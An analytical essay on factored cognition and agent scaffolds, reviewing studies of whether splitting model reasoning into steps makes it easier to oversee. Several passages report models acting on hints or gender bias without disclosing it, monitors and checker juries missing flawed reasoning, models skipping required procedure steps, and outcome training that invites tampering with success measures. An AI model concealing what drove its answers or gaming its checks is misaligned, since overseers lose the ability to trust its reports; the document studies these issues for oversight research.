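Ought's main tool was the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source Python library that runs recipes and records their traces. The user can browse a tree of function calls, compare calls to the same function in a table, or open one call to see its prompt, output and source code. The same recipe can run with a person typing the answers in place of the model. ICE displays the trace so that a programmer can find mistakes, whereas in a probabilistic programming language an inference algorithm works on the trace.

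Reppert and colleagues built a method called iterated decomposition around ICE. A programmer starts with a simple recipe, runs it on questions with known answers, and uses the traces to find which step failed. The programmer then improves that step, for example by splitting it further or giving it more context, and repeats the process.

One task was to read a report of a medical trial, decide whether the trial used a placebo, and describe the placebo if there was one. The starting recipe picked the most relevant paragraph and passed it to a GPT-3 model. It classified 71% of 48 held-out trials correctly and described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20 trials. All 14 misclassified trials used a placebo, and each time the recipe had not picked the part of the report that showed this most clearly.

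Stuhlmüller, who ran this study, added two ways to classify a trial. One was to identify the groups of participants and check whether any looked like a placebo group. The other was to check whether each paragraph indicated a placebo, then combine the answers. Classification accuracy rose to 98%. The accuracy of descriptions, which now drew on several paragraphs, rose to 65%.

The traces showed that almost all of the gain in classification came from asking about each paragraph. The analysis of groups added almost nothing because whenever it found a possible placebo group, it also found that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it classified the case as unclear. Without the traces, one could easily have credited the gain to the whole design.

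The researchers also tried a rule that searched for words such as "open-label" and "placebo". It classified 94% of the trials correctly, only two trials fewer than the full recipe, but it described just 10% of the placebos correctly. The main reason to use the full recipe is therefore that it describes placebos better. The models in this study are now old, so its percentages are weak evidence of how well current models would do the task.

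### Who decides the next step

Reppert and colleagues also classify systems by who decides how to combine the steps. Agent scaffolds differ in the same way. A scaffold is the code around a language model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. In a ReAct loop, named after a 2022 method, the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches.

| Who decides | How it works | Example |
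|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Code fixes the order of calls and the rule for stopping | The Primer's recipe at a set depth |
| Model, within fixed options | Code offers a few branches and the model's reply selects one | Selection-inference with a stopping variable |
| Model, freely | The model picks tools, their inputs and when to finish | A ReAct loop |

An agent loop that the model controls is still a cascade. In round t, the model reads the history hₜ and writes an action aₜ, and the code carries it out and adds the result oₜ to the history. A run of n rounds has probability:

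p(a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) · p(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

If the last action ends the task, its result is empty. The graph is unknown until the run ends, as with selection-inference without its round limit. If the model had a 20% chance of finishing in each round, runs would average five rounds, but about 11% would go beyond ten. The definition allows this because Dohan and colleagues permit "arbitrary control flow and recursion".

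But calling an agent a cascade doesn't make inference practical. Sequential Monte Carlo copies promising partial runs, and copying an agent's run means copying the files, programs and websites it has changed. A sandbox (an isolated computing environment) may allow that, but nobody can take back an email the agent has sent and try a different one.

### Handlers and program-controlled agents

Some recent work has arrived at similar designs without citing the cascades paper. Wang (2025), in *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts*, separates a script from the code that carries out its requests. When the script requests a completion, an effect handler can call a model, send several requests in parallel or return text from a saved trace. Replaying a saved trace fixes the model's outputs, much as an observation fixes a variable, but Wang uses replay for testing, not inference.

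Parallel calls made a search for arithmetic solutions 11 to 13 times faster on the three inputs Wang timed. The paper reports an average speedup of 10.88 times, which is lower than all three results in its table.

Dohan and colleagues had already built their system with effect handlers in 2022. Wang says they knew of no earlier use of handlers for language model scripts, and names probabilistic programming as an inspiration. Both papers cite Pyro, a probabilistic programming language, so their similar use of handlers probably comes from a common source.

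In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want code rather than the model to control the sequence of steps. Their example is a request to fetch eight web pages and summarise each. A model in control might fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, whereas a three-line loop visits all eight. They argue that better models reduce such errors but can't eliminate them, and that the errors compound. If a model picks the right next step 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time. The chance of completing the task correctly is higher if the model can notice and correct its mistakes.

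The proposal still gives the model some control, since the program may prompt the model to choose the next stage and then branch on the reply. Such a system belongs in the middle row of the table. The proposal also limits context less strictly than the Primer, whose subquestions carry no context from the question above them. In the proposal, each call receives everything in the calls above it, plus short summaries of finished work.

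On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, Qi and colleagues' agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and succeeded 86.8% of the time with at most 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The two systems may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving control of the loop into code. Qi and colleagues accept that a self-directed agent may suit open-ended research without a known structure.

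### A team of 1,000 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other like tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a large team at the same company with a simple hierarchy. Anthropic had already used dozens of agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements agents have split it into. Agents could query it to find which pieces were ready to prove. This structure resembles factored cognition, though the paper doesn't mention Ought or cascades.

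In the later experiment, one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Under the prompt, the lead was to divide up the work and the helpers were to expect assignments. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and otherwise organised themselves. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens.

People had still done part of the decomposition by supplying the 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones toward the theorem, along with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The team also used a newer model, so the faster time doesn't show that self-organisation works better than Prove2Me.

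The run's graph as a cascade would be very hard to simplify, because a note in the database could influence any agent that later read it, so few arrows could safely be left out. Factored cognition limits context so that someone can judge each contribution separately, but in this run the proof checker Lean could verify the result regardless of how the agents had reached it.

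## Whether separate steps make model reasoning easier to oversee

Dohan and colleagues mention safety in only one sentence, which cites Eliciting Latent Knowledge. The argument that splitting up reasoning makes AI safer comes mainly from Ought, which stated it most fully in *The spectrum* (2022). That piece contrasts systems people trust because of how they work with systems people trust because of their past results. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though nobody had seen an earlier copy succeed.

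Ought wanted AI systems that people could trust on similar grounds. A system trained only on its results may eventually learn to raise its score in ways nobody wanted, for example by tampering with the sensors that measure success. If developers judge each component by how well it fills a role they understand, there is no overall score to game. Ought's other, more practical reason was that nobody can train a model on the results of 30-year forecasts, but people can judge the steps that go into one.

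The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The answer depends on the intermediate text that people read.
2. Each step is easier to check than the whole.
3. Checks on the steps add up to assurance about the result.
4. Systems built this way perform well enough for people to use them.

### Does the answer depend on the text?

A model can write out a chain of thought and then answer on other grounds. Reppert and colleagues pointed out that the arrangement of the calls can rule out part of this problem. In ordinary chain of thought, the model sees both the question Q and the thought T when it writes the answer A. The graph has arrows Q → T, T → A and Q → A. If a separate call writes the answer and sees only the thought, the arrow Q → A disappears, and the sum over thoughts becomes:

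p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | T) · p(T | Q)

If the answering call receives only the thought, the question can affect the answer only through the thought. Two questions that produce the same thought will then have the same distribution over answers. But the answering call can't use any information that isn't in the thought.

This guarantee is limited because the call that writes the thought still receives the full input. It could write only "the answer is B", or give a respectable reason for a choice made on other grounds. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It chose the woman, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender. Moving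 the final answer to a separate call would leave this bias in place, since gender had already shaped the thought.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran the main early test of separate calls in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Using one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections, they compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them within one call. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context. If the question is whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for instance, one call gives the year The Shins formed and another gives the year Paramore formed.

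The researchers tested whether answers depended on the reasoning. They inserted a mistake into one step, let the model regenerate the later steps, and counted how often the final answer changed. They also added biases to the prompt and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy change under bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 |
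| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 |

The question-and-answer format alone, without separate calls, accounts for about 19 of the 24 points of increased sensitivity to mistakes between the first row and the last. Separate contexts mattered much more for bias. The bias column averages two tests, and nearly all the difference comes from the one in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with chain of thought and 9.2 with factored decomposition. The remaining drop isn't surprising, because the final call still received the original question (the arrow Q → A) and could disregard subanswers.

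Greater sensitivity to every step also has a drawback, because a mistake in any step is more likely to affect the answer.

Luo and colleagues rebuilt factored decomposition for three newer models and tested it on 100 questions designed to bring out social bias. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much each fact in the question influenced the answer and how often the explanation credited it. With decomposition, this correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.73 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma-4-12B, but the uncertainty intervals overlap for all three models. In a closer look at Qwen3.5-27B, decomposition did not reduce the number of influential facts the explanations left out.

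Their own method halved the number, from 12 to 6. It deletes from the question every fact that the model didn't cite as an influence in its first explanation, then asks the model again in a new context, so the deleted facts can't affect the new answer. Combining this method with factored decomposition gave the highest correlation on both Qwen models. The method depends on a second model identifying the facts correctly, and it can't help when the model cites a fact that had no effect.

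Reasoning models, which write at length before answering, have the same problem when the hidden influence is simple. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave eleven models science questions containing hints to wrong answers. Some hints stated the answer, while others required a calculation to decode. When the hint stated the answer, GPT-5.5 chose that answer without admitting it had used the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was only 5 points when the hint needed decoding, and most of the other models also fell close to their no-hint rates. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints, but almost always said so.

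One explanation is that a model can't act on a complicated hint without working it out in writing. Another is that a model may be less likely to follow a hint once it has to reason about it openly, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Models also differ in how much they can work out without writing. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost 44 to 56 points of accuracy at multiplying long numbers, while Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) found a similar but weaker effect with stray details in a prompt. In one setting, a monitor detected their influence 12% of the time, and 51% when using the detail took several steps of reasoning.

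This is awkward for factored cognition, which makes steps small so that people can check them. The model may be able to do a small step without writing anything down, so any reasoning it does write is weak evidence of how it got its output. But if the next call receives only the output, it has to rely on that text.

The text passed between calls may become more important if models stop reasoning in text within each call. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines models whose reasoning steps are continuous internal states, which nobody can read directly. A cascade built from such models would still pass text from one call to the next.

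### Is each step easier to check?

Some steps are plainly easy to check. Anyone can look up when The Shins formed, and a calculator can check a sum. Reppert and colleagues give a more realistic example, a program that had to report how well participants in medical trials had followed the treatment. Like the first placebo recipe, it answered from a single selected paragraph. It got 53% of the answers right, and in most of its errors it wrongly said that the paper didn't mention the matter. In all 51 of these cases, the selected paragraph did not contain the information, so the answering step was correct about the text it was given. When the researchers supplied the right passages, accuracy rose to 77%.

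They found this by comparing the steps with known correct answers. Without those answers, an overseer would have had to read the paper to notice that a sensible reply about one paragraph was wrong about the paper as a whole.

Splitting a task also helps little if most of the reasoning still happens in one call. Suppose a program summarises twelve studies in twelve separate calls, then uses a final call to judge whether the treatment works. The summaries are easy to check against the studies, but the hard part, weighing conflicting results, happens entirely in the last call. An agent that writes a 500-line program in a single action has the same problem. Ought wanted tasks that were both short and meaningful on their own, and warned that a diagram with named parts isn't enough. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a component that looks like a model of the world, but it need not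 represent anything a person would recognise, because training adjusted all the components together to win games.

A checker can miss errors in reasoning even when the trace is complete and readable. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models vote on whether other models had analysed security flaws correctly. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It classified 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Across three analysed models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

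In one case, a model argued that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a string in C, would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this argument, but two human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

A narrower question about those functions might have exposed the mistake. But when Li and colleagues required quoted evidence for each precondition of a flaw, the jury went to the other extreme and accepted almost nothing. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest juror, GPT-5.4, so the scores may not hold for current checkers. The two humans, given the same material, agreed with each other moderately well, so the task wasn't impossible.

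### Do checks on steps add up?

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 0.99 chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

Correlation between the steps' errors can't lower the chance of success much. With 20 steps that each have a 0.01 chance of error, the chance of at least one error can't exceed 20 × 0.01 = 0.20, so the chance of success is at least 0.80 however the errors are correlated. If the errors all fall in the same runs, it rises to 0.99. Correlation does more damage when one call is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and the program then repairs them, the error rate falls to 0.001 per step and the chance of success rises to 0.98. If the checker makes most of the same mistakes as the worker and catches only 20% of wrong steps, the chance of success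 is 0.85.

Voting on each step shows how much independence can buy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini made one move, and the program kept sampling until one move led every other by k votes. If a sample is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of getting all s steps right is

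(1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For 20 steps and p = 0.99, this gives 0.82 with k = 1 (a single sample) and 0.998 with k = 2. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and completed the puzzle without an error.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but they weren't fully independent. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds. Discarding overlong and badly formatted replies reduced these shared errors. Voting doesn't help on a step where the model is more likely to choose the wrong move than the right one. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the right move wins only 23% of the time, and a larger k lowers that percentage further.

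Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so a more accurate checker may also be more likely to share the errors of the model it checks.

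Checking each step is enough only if the steps, done correctly, give the right result. A program might assess whether a medicine is safe by checking whether each of three trials reported serious harm. Each call could correctly answer "no" even though the medicine causes harm after a year, because all three trials lasted only six weeks. Every step would pass inspection, because the mistake was leaving out a step to check how long the trials ran. If the decomposition is adequate with probability 0.9, and an inadequate one always leads to a wrong answer, then even perfect checks on every step can't raise the chance of a right answer above 0.9.

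The Hanoi result doesn't address this problem, because every prompt contained the strategy and the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step. When a question comes without a strategy, someone has to judge the decomposition, and judging it well can require understanding the whole problem. Ought treated decomposition as another task to divide and check. That helps if choosing the subquestions is easier than answering the original question. It often is, but in the medicine example choosing them was the hard part.

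### Can decomposed systems compete?

Ought saw from the start that the pursuit of performance might make separate steps harder to oversee. *The spectrum* concedes that developers can almost always do better on any one measure by training the whole system for it. They might start with a sensible decomposition and then adjust all its parts together, after which the parts no longer have separate meanings. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Ought hoped that one component of an advanced system could preserve the system's structure by rejecting changes that made other components harder to understand, but admitted that this would be harder to achieve.

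Reppert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that process supervision was ahead because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" it on performance unless infrastructure improved. Labelling was part of the problem. An earlier comparison on school mathematics, which they summarise, found that feedback on steps improved the reasoning but needed more human labels.

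The forecast has largely come true for reasoning within a single call. Developers now train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and one call to such a model can solve problems that researchers built chains of prompts to solve in 2022. Programs still divide large jobs among many calls, as with Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents.

A separate question is whether this kind of training makes written reasoning less honest. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3, an open model, at its published training stages. After training on worked examples, it followed plain hints most often but also disclosed this most often. Training on preferences between answers made it follow fewer hints and conceal more of those it did follow. The last stage, which rewarded results that a program could verify, reduced hint-following further and left concealment about the same. The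 study covers only one family of models and one kind of hint, but the increase in concealment came before the outcome-based stage.

Decomposition can also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. A bank that must verify its customers needs to know that the checks took place, even if a model can guess the right verdict without them. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) compared two ways of giving models a written business procedure. In one, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released one instruction at a time, and the model had to report on each step before receiving the next. They ran 15,475 trials with four models across 13 kinds of work.

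A trial counted as following the procedure if the model used at least half of the expected tools. With the whole procedure in the prompt, models reached the right answer without following it in 2.1% to 4.5% of trials. Giving them the procedure one step at a time cut this to 0.2–0.3%. The difference was largest in the customer-verification task. Kimi K2.5 got 71 answers right with the full prompt, 34 of them without following the procedure. With stepwise delivery, it got 54 right but followed the procedure every time.

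| Model | Trials following the procedure | Change in accuracy | Change counting only answers that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | +2.3 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | −2.5 | +0.4 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | −3.8 | −1.7 |

The three more capable models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of accuracy. Ministral's gain of 2.3 points is within the margin of error, but its gain of 6.5 in the last column is not. The losses were largest in procedures with many branches, where a model that sees one instruction at a time can't look ahead. When only answers that followed the procedure counted as correct, accuracy averaged over the four models fell by 21.6 points in video classification but rose by 39.8 in detecting falsified web traffic, where models given the full prompt had often skipped steps. Giving the instructions one at a time also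 cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

Schabert and Peters acknowledge that the drop in shortcuts is partly a result of the design, since the server withholds each instruction until the model reports on the previous one. Their measure also doesn't account for the order of the tool calls or whether the model used what the tools returned. When they required every expected tool instead of half, the gain in following the procedure reversed for two models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They don't regard the stricter figures as reliable either, because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task needs.

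Stepwise delivery also makes a model follow a badly written procedure faithfully. In pilot runs on customer service, stepwise delivery scored 14 points below the full prompt. The step records showed that this was because the instructions had the model check whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether it was already resolved. Another AI agent used the records to reorder the two checks in under a minute, which reduced the gap to 4 points.
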